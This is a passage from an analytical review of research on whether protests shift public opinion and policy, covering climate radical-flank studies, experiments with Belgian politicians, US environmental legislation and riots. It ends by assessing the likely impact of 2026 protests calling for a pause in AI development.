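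The link is statistically clear but weak. Average awareness rose by 0.21 between the surveys. Multiplying that by 0.14 gives an expected rise of 0.03 in identification with Friends of the Earth, compared with an observed rise of 0.08. For support, the same calculation gives an expected rise of 0.02, compared with an observed 0.06. So even if the whole link is causal, the motorway protest accounts for only about a third of Friends of the Earth's gains in those two weeks.

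The link between greater awareness of Just Stop Oil and greater support for Friends of the Earth may not be causal, because nobody assigned people at random to hear about the blockade. Someone who followed the climate summit closely that week would have seen more news about Just Stop Oil, and might have warmed to Friends of the Earth because of the summit. Social Change Lab reasonably replies that such a person should also have become more supportive of climate policies, and people whose awareness rose did not. Their estimated change in policy support was slightly negative (−0.05, standard error 0.04). This makes the summit a less likely explanation, though support could not have risen much among people who already favoured strong climate policies.

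The survey itself may have created some of the effect. It asked about both groups one after the other, which makes people more likely to compare them. The researchers acknowledge that the contrast might be weaker for someone who only watched the news. Respondents may also have noticed Just Stop Oil more during the following week because they had already answered questions about it.

For a campaign that wants to change policy, the result on policy support matters more. The *Radical Flank Effect Survey Questions* included a seven-point question on whether the government should stop granting licences for oil and gas production, which was Just Stop Oil's own demand. People who became more aware of the group did not become more likely to favour the policies in the survey. Awareness may have made sceptics more hostile and sympathisers more supportive, but that pattern was clear only in comparisons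 between different people. In the before-and-after data, it could easily have been due to chance.

Social Change Lab had polled the public around an earlier Just Stop Oil campaign, against oil depots in April 2022, and found no loss of support for climate policies. Each poll surveyed a new sample of roughly 2,000 people, so chance could produce a 3-point gap between polls and hide a modest backlash. In *Disruptive climate protests in the UK didn't lead to a loss*, the researchers acknowledge that they would also have missed any backlash after their last survey on 19 April. They considered checking whether views changed more among people who knew more about the protests, but decided this was too open to bias. The November design is better because it tracks the same people over time, though it still depends on who chose to follow news of the protests.

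### What people think of an invented protest

Survey experiments randomly assign participants to read descriptions of protests that differ only in what the protesters do, so the results don't depend on who follows the news.

Psychologists usually report the results as *d*, the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the standard deviation of the answers. By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is a small effect. It means that the average person in one group scores higher than 58 percent of the other group. On a yes-or-no question that splits people evenly, it corresponds to a gap of about 10 percentage points, which would be a very large shift in a national poll. On the same scale, the national shift after George Floyd's death was 0.08, and Gethin and Pons can rule out a change in protest counties of more than 0.02.

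A meta-analysis by Orazani and colleagues (2021) pooled experiments comparing nonviolent with violent movements. According to Dickens's summary, people who read about nonviolent protest are more likely to express support for the cause. This agrees with Wasow's finding about white voters in the 1960s. The pooled average may be too high, because online experiments are cheap to run and researchers can easily abandon those that show no effect.

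Most current protest in rich democracies is nonviolent, so the harder question is about tactics that are disruptive or destructive but injure nobody. Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff argued that extreme actions make people identify less with a movement and can also harm moderate groups. A later experiment, *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, tested actions such as blocking public transport and damaging infrastructure. Compared with a control group, people who read about these actions were less supportive of the activists and of policies such as a carbon tax, and less willing to join the climate movement. These drops were larger when the actions were more extreme.

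That experiment found no sign that moderates gained. Simpson and colleagues (2022) had found the opposite in two online experiments with 2,772 people, one on animal rights and one on climate. The radical group's tactics, rather than how much it demanded, increased support for a moderate group. Simpson is also an author of the published M25 study, so the two main positive results on climate don't come from fully separate teams.

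The conflicting results may depend on what people are comparing. Testori (2026) points out in *Do Words Matter* that research on radical flanks is about comparative judgments between factions. Friends of the Earth can look better beside Just Stop Oil while people's opinion of climate protest in general gets worse. This would explain why moderates gained in some studies while support for policies didn't, but not why the later experiment, which also asked about a moderate group, found no gain for it.

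In a 2025 study, Nylund and colleagues showed descriptions of climate protests to 178 Australian psychology students and 511 people in Britain, according to Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025). Some read about a peaceful rally with placards and others about activists who blockaded and spray-painted a property. The extreme tactics turned people against the activists, but the researchers found no evidence that these tactics reduced support for the wider movement or for climate action.

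Finding no evidence of harm to the movement is weak reassurance with samples of this size. If half of the 511 British participants read each version, the margin of error on *d* is about 0.17 in either direction, so the study could have missed a drop of nearly 9 percentage points on an evenly split yes-or-no question. The experiments agree much more closely about the activists themselves, who lose support when they use extreme tactics.

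Protest may be riskier for causes that fewer people support. *Protest Movements*, from Faunalytics, a group that does research for animal advocates, mentions one of the group's own studies, in which protests made people behave less favourably towards animals. It also reports polling that suggests disruption is safest when a cause is already popular. Climate action is popular in Britain, so the British studies are a poor guide to causes that most people have never considered.

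An experiment on an invented protest can show how people react when they read about it, but not whether the reaction lasts. That reaction is also only part of a real protest's effect. In the experiment, the researcher chooses what the description emphasises, whereas journalists covering a real protest may write about traffic jams and arrests without mentioning the demand.

The most important difference between these experiments and real protests is that the experiments give every tactic the same audience. Suppose a peaceful rally raises support by 2 points among people who hear about it, and a blockade lowers it by 1 point. An experiment would record a difference of 3 points. But if 5 percent of the country hears about the rally and 90 percent hears about the blockade, the rally raises national support by 0.1 points and the blockade lowers it by 0.9, while bringing the issue to 18 times as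 many people. Whether that attention is worth the lost support depends on which the campaign lacks more, and these experiments don't measure attention.

Climate Matters' *Study of the month*, by researchers in Hamburg, similarly recommends that campaigners check regularly whether a tactic still has public support, because coverage is more likely to be about the issue when people see the protest as legitimate. It gives the example of Last Generation, a German group known for blocking roads, which renamed itself New Generation to try to escape its reputation. In Britain, Just Stop Oil announced in March 2025 that it would end its disruptive protests, and claimed to have won its demand on new licences.

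### Social Change Lab's review

Social Change Lab has also tried to sum up the whole literature. Ozden and Glover (2022) rated their confidence in nine claims in a first draft, *Initial research on social movements & protest*. They had strong confidence that protest can have significant short-term effects, medium confidence that it can influence votes and public opinion, and low confidence that it can influence policy or change opinion in the long term. The final report added polls, case studies and interviews with experts and policymakers, and scored the results from 1 to 5. Ozden had previously run the protest group Animal Rebellion and worked on strategy for another, Extinction Rebellion.

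The draft rated the evidence for a claim by how many studies supported it. Seven or more made the evidence strong, three to six made it medium, and fewer than three, or mixed results, made it low. Ozden and Glover called these limits somewhat arbitrary, but critics objected to counting studies at all. If researchers ran 280 tests of a tactic that did nothing, about seven would show a statistically significant benefit by chance, which this rule would count as strong evidence. Using the percentage of studies that support a claim would be better, but it wouldn't help if studies that found nothing were never published.

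The wording of the claims is a more basic problem. "Protest *can* influence public opinion" is true if a single protest ever did so, and it doesn't help a campaigner estimate the odds for the next one. It is compatible with everything Gethin and Pons found, including 13 movements with no clear effect. Faunalytics' summary of the final report includes a warning that protest movements run a high risk of achieving nothing good for their cause. That warning is at least as useful to someone planning a campaign as the confidence ratings.

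Faunalytics also repeats the report's estimate that large protests shift public opinion by 2 to 10 percent. Its example is the finding that the Democratic vote share rose by nearly 6 percent for each additional 1 percent of a county's population that joined the Black Lives Matter protests. That finding concerns votes rather than opinion, and most protests attract far less than 1 percent of residents. It also comes from the rainfall analysis that failed most of its placebo tests.

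Dickens, who reviewed the report in 2025, concluded that its core claims were well supported but that it overstated the strength of some of the evidence. He set aside two of the five voting studies that Social Change Lab judged best because they only showed correlations. One covered protests and elections across Europe, and the other covered Republican voting in counties where the Ku Klux Klan had been active. He also left out laboratory experiments, since what people tell a researcher may not match what they do. His approval applies mainly to the claims about voting. Medium confidence is too high for the claim about public opinion if it refers to an ordinary protest, given how little the American polls moved and how uncertain the pooled weather estimate is.

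## Effects on legislators, laws and public spending

Most protesters want a law, a budget or a decision from officials, but Social Change Lab had only low confidence that protest influences policy. One reason is that there are few policy changes to study. A pollster can interview a thousand people every day, but a legislature may pass only two or three important laws on a subject in a decade. Each law also has many causes. A clean-air act might follow a big march, but also a smog disaster, a change of government and years of lobbying. If it passes eight years after the march, nobody can be sure that the march contributed. Public opinion may also drive both the march and the law.

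Getting a policy it wanted isn't proof that a group influenced the decision either. *The Political Consequences of Social Movements* (Amenta, Caren and colleagues, 2010), a review of the sociological research, cites the US Labor Department's affirmative action rules. Asian Americans, Latinos and American Indians benefited from the rules although the organisations representing them had made little effort to win inclusion, while white ethnic groups campaigned to be included and failed.

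Amenta and colleagues divide lawmaking into setting the agenda, writing the content of a bill, passing it and putting it into practice. In the studies they review, protest has most influence on the agenda. That makes sense, because a committee can hold a hearing without committing itself to anything. The later stages require other skills. The Townsend Plan, which demanded pensions of $200 a month for elderly Americans, quickly gained almost a million members in 1934, but it couldn't present coherent testimony to Congress. Its opponents then used the $200 demand to discredit its bill, which offered less. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, legislators drafting a bill may ask movement organisations for expert information, such as which species most urgently need protection.

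### Belgian politicians and an invented demonstration

An experiment avoids the problem that public opinion can drive both protest and policy. For *Demonstrating Power*, Ruud Wouters and Stefaan Walgrave of the University of Antwerp sent interviewers with laptops to Belgian politicians' offices in spring 2015. The 269 participants were ministers, party leaders and members of the national and regional parliaments. They made up 65 percent of those contacted, a very high response rate for politicians.

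Each politician watched two invented television reports, each about a minute long, on a march in Brussels for a quicker and clearer asylum procedure. The crowd was either about 500, fewer than expected, or more than 5,000, more than expected. The marchers either all made the same demand or mixed it with calls for peace in Syria. They either walked calmly or broke shop windows, and they either had another march planned or didn't. The second report reversed every one of these features of the first.

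After each report the politicians answered questions on scales from 0 to 10. The table shows how much each feature raised the answers, with standard errors of about 0.1.

| Feature of the march | Importance of the issue | Agreement with the marchers | Willingness to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | +0.35 | +0.28 | +0.44 |
| United | +0.28 | +0.35 | +0.35 |
| Peaceful | +0.03 | +0.38 | +0.12 |
| Committed to further protest | +0.18 | +0.11 | +0.16 |

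Size and unity affected all three answers. Peaceful behaviour made politicians more sympathetic but did not clearly make them more willing to speak out or ask a question in parliament. The effects of commitment could all be due to chance. A march with all four features scored 6.4 for agreement, compared with 5.3 for a march with none.

The politicians' existing views mattered much more. The model predicts an agreement score of 8.6 for the kind of politician most favourable to asylum seekers and 2.4 for the least favourable. Wouters and Walgrave found no sign that the features affected left-wing and right-wing politicians differently, and suggest that the effects may be universal. But with about 245 politicians in each analysis, they could reliably detect a difference between left and right only if it was at least about as large as the effects themselves.

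Every report in the experiment showed a demonstration, so the results establish that strong marches impress politicians more than weak ones do, but not that a march impresses them more than no march. A small, divided and violent march might have a worse effect than no march. The larger crowd also exceeded expectations, so the experiment can't separate the effect of size from the effect of surprise, and on Lohmann's theory only the surprise would matter.

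Protest size mattered less in a later experiment. Leuschner (2024), in *Experimental Evidence from Belgium on Local Politicians’ Engagement with Protests*, described protests to 1,003 local politicians and varied how peaceful and large they were and how easily politicians could act on the demand. The politicians were most responsive to peaceful protests, while size mainly affected the party's agenda. Neither experiment provides evidence that violence helps protesters. The two differ in the level of government, the cause and the questions, so it's hard to say why size mattered less in the second.

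### Hearings, bills and laws

Legislators also seem to pay attention to protest in their districts. The Climate Emergency Fund summarises a 2023 study by Schürmann, in which German legislators posted more about the climate on Facebook, and engaged more with climate policy in debates, after the number of Fridays for Future protests in their districts rose. Repeated protests strengthened the effect. This fits the political scientist Gillion's argument, which Wouters and Walgrave draw on, that representatives learn from protest what a part of the public wants. But the protests may have grown where local voters were becoming more worried anyway, and a legislator can post about the climate without voting for anything. The Tea Party study had a better design and measured votes, finding about one extra conservative vote per member of Congress.

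Walgrave and Vliegenthart, in *The Complex Agenda-Setting Power of Protest*, followed 25 issues in Belgium from 1993 to 2000. Demonstrations affected later attention to an issue in parliament, government and legislation, partly through the media, and the size of the effect differed between the three. Large demonstrations in particular affected legislation. But attention to an issue does not imply agreement with the protesters, since a law that made asylum harder to get would presumably count as much as one that made it easier.

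Research on the United States has concentrated on environmental law, and the evidence that protest affects hearings is better than the evidence that it affects laws. Johnson, Agnone and McCarthy (2006) compared two stages of policymaking and concluded that the environmental movement had spurred Congress to take up its issues. *Cross-Cutting Influences of Environmental Protest and Legislation* (Olzak and Soule, 2009) covers the years 1961 to 1990. Amenta and colleagues cite it as showing that institutional forms of protest influenced congressional hearings, whereas Wouters and Walgrave list it among studies with little or no evidence that the frequency of protest matters. These descriptions can both be right if only some kinds of protest had an effect.

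The clearest null result comes from *Friends or Foes*, which tracked more than 12,000 environmental bills in Congress between 1973 and 1996. Protest by constituents did not affect how fast a bill passed. Bills moved faster when there were more environmental lobbying organisations, and they did better when the sponsor's environmental voting record was close to the middle of Congress. With so many bills, this is stronger evidence than a null result from a small study, but most bills never become law, and the number that do limits what such a study can detect. The study also covers only what happens once a bill exists, so protest could have helped to get some of the 12,000 written.

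### Taking public opinion into account

The sociologist Paul Burstein has long argued that studies of protest and policy leave out the public. According to *Useless Protest* (Giugni 2007), Burstein and Linton claimed in 2002 that when researchers find a direct effect of protest on policy, it shrinks or disappears once they include public preferences in the model. In *Testing Theories about Advocacy and Public Policy*, Burstein reviewed every test of theories of how advocacy affects policy in 25 major journals between 2000 and 2018. The 19 theories were mostly similar, and they explained advocates' influence by politicians' concern about elections. Most of them would lead us to expect the result that Burstein and Linton described, because a politician who already knows from polls how people will vote has less to learn from a march.

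But adjusting for opinion can also remove a real effect. Suppose Congress passes 12 environmental laws in a typical year with many protests and 8 in a quiet year, but the gap shrinks to 9 and 8 when we compare years with the same level of public concern. If concern rose first and produced both the protests and the laws, then protest added one law a year. If protest raised the concern, it may have added all four. The totals are the same either way, so we need to know which came first. Gethin and Pons found that most recent American protests barely changed people's views, which suggests that adjusting for views usually removes little of protest's effect. Adjusting for salience is riskier, because protest does raise it for a while.

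Sociologist Jon Agnone thinks protest and public opinion depend on each other to influence policy. His study of federal environmental laws from 1960 to 1998 found that protest directly affected legislation, according to the Climate Emergency Fund. *Research shows protests get action on the environment* (2004), a University of Washington account of an earlier version of the study, quotes him as saying that public opinion generally doesn't matter by itself. In his account, most people tell pollsters they favour the environment, and lawmakers agree but do nothing "unless people start protesting". Protest then draws politicians' attention to a view the public already held. Congress also passed more environmental laws in election years, when voters were paying attention.

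Agnone's account fits what polls show about salience, but it's hard to reconcile with *Friends or Foes*. National protest might increase the number of environmental laws by getting more bills onto the agenda, even if local protest doesn't speed up any particular bill. That would explain both results, though neither study tests it.

Giugni counted environmental, antinuclear and peace protests reported in the Sunday and Monday editions of the *New York Times* from 1975 to 1995, then checked whether years with more protest preceded changes in five measures of policy: federal and state spending on the environment, the production of nuclear energy, permits for new nuclear plants, and defence spending. None of them moved clearly in the direction the protesters wanted. More peace protest preceded faster growth in defence spending, though the link was significant only at the 10 percent level. The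 most likely explanation is that Ronald Reagan's military build-up provoked the protests and continued for years after they began.

Giugni also found that protest didn't shift public opinion on any of the three issues. But he had only about 20 annual observations for policy and even fewer for opinion. The correlation between antinuclear protest and the growth of nuclear energy was −0.31, and with 20 observations the true figure could be between about −0.66 and +0.15. So the study is consistent with protest having either no effect or a large effect on nuclear power.

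### Concessions after riots

Officials may make concessions to prevent more unrest, even when most voters dislike the people causing it. Some research on the 1960s finds that social spending rose after riots, as Robinson pointed out in his criticism of Wasow. Amenta and colleagues cite 2001 work by the political scientist Fording as part of the evidence that movements can also lead to repression or heavier policing. A government can increase social spending and policing in the same budget. A rise in spending after a riot doesn't prove that the riot caused it, because riots broke out mostly in big cities, where demands on welfare may already have been growing.

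The Los Angeles riot of 1992 is easier to study because its timing was unrelated to the electoral calendar. It began on 29 April, after a jury acquitted four white police officers whom a bystander had filmed beating Rodney King, a Black motorist. It left 54 people dead. Five weeks later, Californians voted in a primary on two funding measures, one for public schools and one for universities. They had voted on a similar pair in June 1990.

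Enos, Kaufman and Sands, in *Can Violent Protest Change Local Policy Support*, treated school funding as a policy connected to the rioters' grievances, since very few white children attended the schools near the riot. They used university funding to remove any general change in views on education:

effect = (change in support for schools) − (change in support for universities)

Across 1,676 voting precincts within about 30 kilometres of the riot's starting point, the estimated gain for schools was 4.9 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 3.7 to 6.1), with gains of 7.3 points among Black voters and 2.8 among white voters. The gain was larger closer to the riot, and San Diego, San Francisco and the state as a whole showed no similar gain.

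Across Los Angeles County, however, the gain was only 0.3 points. If it was 4.9 points near the riot, relative support for schools must have fallen in the rest of the county, unless the two figures weight voters very differently. Enos and colleagues use the county figure as evidence that nothing else was raising support for schools. It could also mean that people further away reacted against the riot, in which case the extra votes from people near it would have made little difference in a county-wide contest.

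Enos and colleagues think the riot worked mainly by bringing in new voters. In the week after it, 24,587 people in the area registered to vote, compared with 5,579 in the week before. Officials had extended the registration deadline, so some of those people would have registered anyway, but the late surge was unusually large compared with other elections. The new voters were more often Black and more often Democrats, and in 2004 they voted as regularly as people who had registered just before the riot. In a survey, by contrast, Black residents' support for education spending did not change. The riot's effect also can't be fully separated from the verdict's. People who lived near where the riot started had the most reason to be angry with the Los Angeles police, and might have registered in large numbers even without the riot.

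This result can be true even if Wasow is right that riots lost the Democrats white votes in 1968. Enos and colleagues studied how people near a single riot voted on school funding, while Wasow studied how people up to 100 miles from one of many riots voted for president. Suppose a riot raises support for a party by 5 points among the tenth of a state's voters who live nearby and lowers it by 1 point among everyone else. Statewide, the party gains 0.5 points from the first group and loses 0.9 from the second, a net loss of 0.4 points. A city council member whose voters all live near the riot then has good reason to make concessions, while a candidate for governor has good reason to promise more police.

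Enos and colleagues add that a single riot may attract sympathy while a long series produces a backlash. They also suspect that some earlier research mistook an existing conservative trend for a reaction to riots. Wasow tried to deal with that problem by basing estimates on rainfall.

### Police reform after 2020

Black Lives Matter protesters made demands that cities could meet quickly. *Protest changes policy when communities stay organized*, a Brookings commentary, reports research finding that cities with large, sustained and well-organised protests adopted more police reforms. These cities were more likely to require training on implicit bias, restrict the use of force, set up civilian oversight and ban no-knock warrants, which let police enter a home without announcing themselves.

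A city with many liberal voters and established activist groups is likely to have both bigger protests and a council that already favours reform, so the relationship between mobilisation and reform that Brookings calls "not speculative" may not be causal. The research measures the adoption of rules, not their enforcement, and a ban on no-knock warrants has an effect only if judges and police departments follow it.

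Gethin and Pons's revised paper, the most systematic recent work, is less encouraging. It also covers policy and reports only limited effects across the movements they studied. Research on police reform, by contrast, focuses on the one American movement in years that was followed by a clear shift in opinion. Both results could be right if protest helps to change laws only under unusual conditions.

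### When governments give way

Amenta and colleagues looked for those conditions in 45 articles published in leading journals between 2001 and 2009, which contain 54 analyses of a movement's political effects. The influence was strong in 18 analyses, moderate in 20, weak in 12, absent in 3 and negative in 1. These figures overstate the influence of protest, because many of the analyses measure a movement by its membership or number of organisations rather than by its protests, and because researchers mostly chose famous movements. Influence was weak, absent or negative in only 3 of the 24 analyses of labour, Black civil rights and feminism, compared with 13 of the 30 analyses of other movements.

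In 47 of the 50 analyses with a positive effect, the effect depended on something besides the movement, such as a sympathetic party in power. Giugni similarly concludes that protest needs allies in office and favourable opinion at the same time, but his test can't quite establish this. To look for a joint effect, he multiplied the number of protests by the Democrats' share of seats in Congress and used the product as the only predictor of policy. A larger Democratic share was itself associated with faster growth in environmental spending, so the product could predict spending even if protest had no effect.

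The Townsend Plan is better evidence for the importance of allies, because it helped to elect some. It endorsed candidates, and having more of them in office was associated with higher spending on old-age programmes. Amenta and colleagues argue that politicians fear losing the next election much more than they fear protesters occupying their offices. Wouters and Walgrave hope that protest can also turn sitting politicians into allies, but by their own figures, even the most impressive march would leave agreement at only about 3 out of 10 among the politicians least favourable to asylum seekers.

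Favourable public opinion probably helps most where politicians have been ignoring it, as Agnone believes they did with the environment. According to Amenta and colleagues, movements have trouble changing a policy when the public already has very strong views on it. They also struggle with military matters and issues where much money or power is at stake, because powerful opponents then have reason to fight back. About a million people protested against nuclear weapons in New York in June 1982, in one of the largest demonstrations in American history, but Reagan's military build-up continued.

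Demands that require little of officials are easier to win, which may be why the evidence is strongest for hearings, speeches and Facebook posts. This may also explain which police reforms cities adopted after 2020. A department can hold implicit bias training without losing any officers, and none of the reforms that Brookings lists cuts police budgets.

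## How far the findings apply to campaigns on AI

Campaigners on AI mostly want governments or companies to temporarily stop building more powerful systems. That is a much bigger concession than sending police officers on a training course, and the campaigners' protests have so far been very small. ReadWrite's *'Pause AI' protestors are fighting to put AI development on hold* (2024) reports that about 20 people gathered outside a government department in London in May 2024, as part of a protest that PauseAI, a group started in 2023, said covered 14 cities.

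### Who protests, and for what

PauseAI wants a pause on advanced general-purpose AI, eventually secured by a binding treaty. It keeps to moderate methods. *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* (da Rui and Fournes) describes the group's marches as a way of showing politicians how large and serious its support is. Stop AI wants a permanent ban on AI that is smarter than humans, and uses non-violent civil resistance. In October 2024 it announced a sit-in at the gate of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. It claimed that a small group could "very easily" stop development by repeatedly blocking offices and data centres. *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* (2024), written by an organiser, expresses a more modest hope of being a persistent nuisance to the company while drawing public attention.

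Michaël Trazzi leads Stop the AI Race, which has held several marches in San Francisco. In September 2025 he went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office, while another activist, Guido Reichstadter, did the same outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco. Trazzi's group has since shifted its demands from companies towards governments. In March 2026 marchers wanted the leading laboratories to pause together, according to Tech Newsday's *AI safety groups protest in San Francisco, demand development pause* (2026). By July, Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices* reports, Trazzi was asking for an international halt that would include China but leave existing systems in use. In November, five days before the presidents of the United States and China were due to meet, demonstrators called for a treaty between the two countries to ban superintelligence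 (AI that surpasses human abilities), according to enikos.gr's *«Stop The AI Race»*.

Other campaigns are more concerned with jobs, the environment or democracy. Pull the Plug, co-founded by Frieda Lurken, who also co-founded Extinction Rebellion, wants citizens' assemblies with legal force to decide how AI develops, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*. Climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labour unions founded the American group Irreplaceable, which launched in August 2026 and organised a national walkout on 20 October. The group's goal is federal legislation, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026). In Denver7's *Artificial Intelligence freeze walkouts hit Denver, Golden, and Fort Collins*, a Colorado organiser calls for a statewide moratorium on AI and limits on data centres.

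These groups often march together but disagree about a lot. *Michael Trazzi's quick takes* quotes the blogger Scott Alexander's estimate that about half the participants come from groups such as those opposed to data centres. *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* (2026) is by someone who joined a London march believing that superintelligence would kill everyone, but who is otherwise enthusiastic about AI and considers the worry about its water use dumb.

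### How many people turn out

PauseAI (2026) counted more than 300 people at its London march on 28 February and called it the largest protest ever to focus specifically on AI. Pull the Plug put the day's total at 500, including a discussion afterwards. A San Francisco march in July may have been slightly bigger. rf-news' *San Francisco* gives about 350 and calls it the largest demonstration against AI development in American history, while the *San Francisco Chronicle*, which Hindustan Times quotes, counted just over 200. Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026) and News' *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (2026), which report on two of the autumn marches, give only rough numbers.

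| Date | Place | Turnout | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February 2026 | London | 300 at the peak, 500 over the day | Transformer |
| March 2026 | San Francisco | Nearly 200 | Tech Newsday |
| July 2026 | San Francisco | Over 200, or about 350 | Hindustan Times; rf-news |
| 17 September 2026 | San Francisco | Dozens | Africanews |
| 20 October 2026 | 50 US cities and campuses | About two dozen outside OpenAI | KQED |
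| 14 November 2026 | San Francisco | About 150 | enikos.gr |
| 21 November 2026 | London | Hundreds | A News |

Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told Transformer that the February march would be tiny compared with what came next. London's crowd had grown from a few dozen the previous summer to about 300, but nine months later it was again in the hundreds. In San Francisco, Saturday turnout fell from at least 200 in July to about 150 in November. The November rally was one of about 20 that the organisers had announced around the world, so support may have spread out rather than shrunk. The September and October protests fell on working days, so their small crowds are less informative.

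Nearly all of these protests have been peaceful. Earlier protests at OpenAI's headquarters had led to arrests, but in July the police closed streets for the march, according to rf-news. In November 2025, OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay indoors after an alleged threat from a man previously associated with Stop AI. The group said it remained committed to non-violence, and its organisers had already refused to work with anyone planning violence. Da Rui and Fournes write that PauseAI will not ally with people whom they expect to foster violence. One man's alleged threat has little in common with the 137 riots of April 1968, so we can't use Wasow's estimates to judge whether it reduced support for the campaigns.

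### Concern about AI and votes about AI

Many Americans are worried about AI. UA.News' *More than 50 US cities protest against AI development* reports, citing the broadcaster France 24, that 71 percent of Americans believe AI will lead to job losses. In a spring 2025 Gallup poll, 80 percent of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. The poll predates the incidents of summer 2026, and people who support such rules may not support a pause.

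Neither number measures salience, which is how much the issue matters to voters. Suppose 70 of every 100 voters favour a pause, but only one of them would change their vote over it. The other 30 oppose a pause, and three of them would change their votes over it, perhaps because they work in the industry. A politician who sides with the majority would then gain one vote and lose three.

Da Rui and Fournes think politicians face something like this calculation. At their conference in Brussels in February 2026, Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with them but asked for more public support. In Boston 25 News' *From classrooms to State House* (2026), David Green, an organiser of the Boston walkout, similarly argued that polls show growing concern but politicians need focused pressure before they write a policy. Agnone gives a similar account of environmental law, in which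 lawmakers ignored a popular view until people protested.

The American polling evidence gives this argument some support, because protests made their issues more prominent for a few weeks or months. But the smallest of the 14 movements that Gethin and Pons studied had about 12,000 recorded participants, while the largest American march on AI had about 350. A crowd that small may not measurably affect what the public thinks about, but it could still affect a politician who learns that some of the marchers live in her district.

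### Conditions in the studied cases

The Tea Party is the most useful comparison because it was a reform campaign in a democracy and there is fairly good evidence that it had an effect.

| | Tea Party rallies, 2009 | AI campaigns, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | Lower taxes and a smaller federal government | A pause, a treaty, or limits on data centres |
| Participants | 440,000 to 810,000 in one day | 200 to 350 at the largest American march |
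| Spread | More than 500 rallies | About 50 cities and campuses |
| Party that gained votes | Republicans | Unclear |
| Who has to act | Congress | Companies, Congress and foreign governments |

A campaign for AI regulation falls outside the NAVCO data, so the success rates of 53 and 26 percent don't apply to it. That doesn't mean a pause in AI development is easier to win than a revolution. Amenta and colleagues found that movements struggle on military matters and where much money or power is at stake, and AI involves all of these. The nuclear freeze campaign also wanted to stop a race with a foreign rival, and a protest by a million people in New York didn't halt Reagan's arms build-up.

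Tea Party supporters could vote for Republicans, but it is less clear which party someone should vote for to slow down AI. The groups behind the October walkout lean left. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists the Sunrise Movement, National Nurses United and the Women's March among its partners, and the two senators it quotes are Chris Murphy, a Democrat, and Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats. If concern about AI becomes a reason to vote Democratic, the campaigns may gain a powerful ally, as the Townsend Plan did by helping to elect friendly candidates. But a treaty needs a two-thirds majority in the Senate, which neither party is likely to have on its own.

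The biggest difference is that the heads of AI companies don't stand for election, whereas nearly all the evidence on protest concerns voters and the politicians who need their votes. Protesters can still try to influence a company's customers or staff. In September, Africanews reports, they urged employees of OpenAI and Anthropic to leave their jobs. Losing its best researchers would certainly matter to a company, but a protest by a few dozen people is a weak reason to resign from a well-paid job, and employees who fear the technology already had a strong reason to leave.

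Competition makes it harder for a company to agree to campaigners' demands. Zack M. Davis, a former software engineer who took part in the November rally, said that if only Anthropic slowed down, OpenAI would take the lead, and if only the United States did, China would. It is easier for a company to promise to pause if everyone else does, because it doesn't have to pause until the last rival signs. For the same reason, winning that promise from two or three companies would be a smaller victory than it sounds. Trazzi also complains that some executives have said only what they would "expect" to do, without committing to it.

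American protesters can't put electoral pressure on the Chinese government. They can ask their own government to negotiate, and people in other countries can press theirs, but none of the studies covers influence this indirect. The rallies announced for November included ones in Paris, Montreal and Berlin. The French, Canadian and German governments could support a treaty but couldn't stop an American or Chinese laboratory by themselves.

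Campaigns against single data centres fit the studied conditions much better. A council or utility regulator must decide on one building by a set date, and its members may answer to the people who live nearby. A hundred residents at a hearing could be a noticeable share of the voters in a small town. So a local campaign has a better chance of getting what it asks for, though the company may then build elsewhere. Many protesters simply want fewer data centres, but a local victory does little for those who want to stop the development of superintelligence.

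### The distance to 3.5 percent

The July march drew about one person for every million Americans. To reach the 3.5 percent figure, which is 12 million people in the United States, the crowd would have to grow about 34,000-fold. In Britain, 3.5 percent is about 2.4 million people, or 4,800 times the 500 whom Pull the Plug counted in London.

The October walkout may have drawn more people than any single march. If each of the 50 places had attracted two dozen people, as OpenAI's office did, the total would have been 1,200. If the average had been 100, the total would have been 5,000, or about 0.04% of 12 million.

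Three days before the walkout, "No Kings" held its fourth national day of protest. San Francisco Bay Times' *Fourth Nationwide No Kings Day of Action Focused on Voter Mobilization* (2026) gives an estimated 9 million participants, about 2.6 percent of the US population. The movement's own count for its March protest was at least 8 million, according to news.at's *Landesweite Anti-Trump-Proteste vor US-Kongresswahlen* (2026). In October the organisers replaced mass rallies with events such as motorcades, concerts and neighbourhood gatherings, where participants are harder to define. Even by the generous estimate of 9 million, a movement with a famous opponent and 3,000 local events fell about a quarter short of 3.5 percent.

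The 3.5 percent figure describes struggles to bring down governments, so it doesn't mean that AI campaigns need 12 million people. But campaigners who cite it as a target can't take comfort from it either, because their campaigns are currently far smaller than the ones it describes.

### What a march of 5,000 would be worth

Suppose an AI group brought 5,000 people to a march in San Francisco. At the Tea Party study's 12.6 votes per protester:

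5,000 × 12.6 = 63,000 votes

Even for the Tea Party, the multiplier is very uncertain. Across its confidence interval, the 63,000 figure ranges from 20,000 to 105,000, and using the study's highest crowd counts would lower it to about 30,000.

Extrapolating to AI raises larger problems. The 12.6 votes all went to one party, but an AI march might bring out voters for both. If 63,000 people voted because of the march and 55 percent of them chose Democrats, the Democrats' net gain would be only 6,300 votes. Those voters might also not know where either candidate stands on AI, in which case Congress would learn nothing about AI from the election result.

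Where the votes are cast matters too. If 63,000 votes were spread evenly over the 435 House districts, each would get about 145, enough to decide only the very closest races. If they were all in San Francisco, they would be cast in a district that Democrats already win easily.

The Tea Party rallies probably gained votes by leaving behind local groups across the country, which is an even better reason not to use the multiplier. A single march with many participants from out of town might leave behind one new group or none. The 12.6 figure also describes protesters who would have stayed home in the rain, while those who travel to an AI march in 2026 are probably more committed. They may be better organisers, or they may already spend their weekends on the cause, in which case the march would not lead them to do anything extra.

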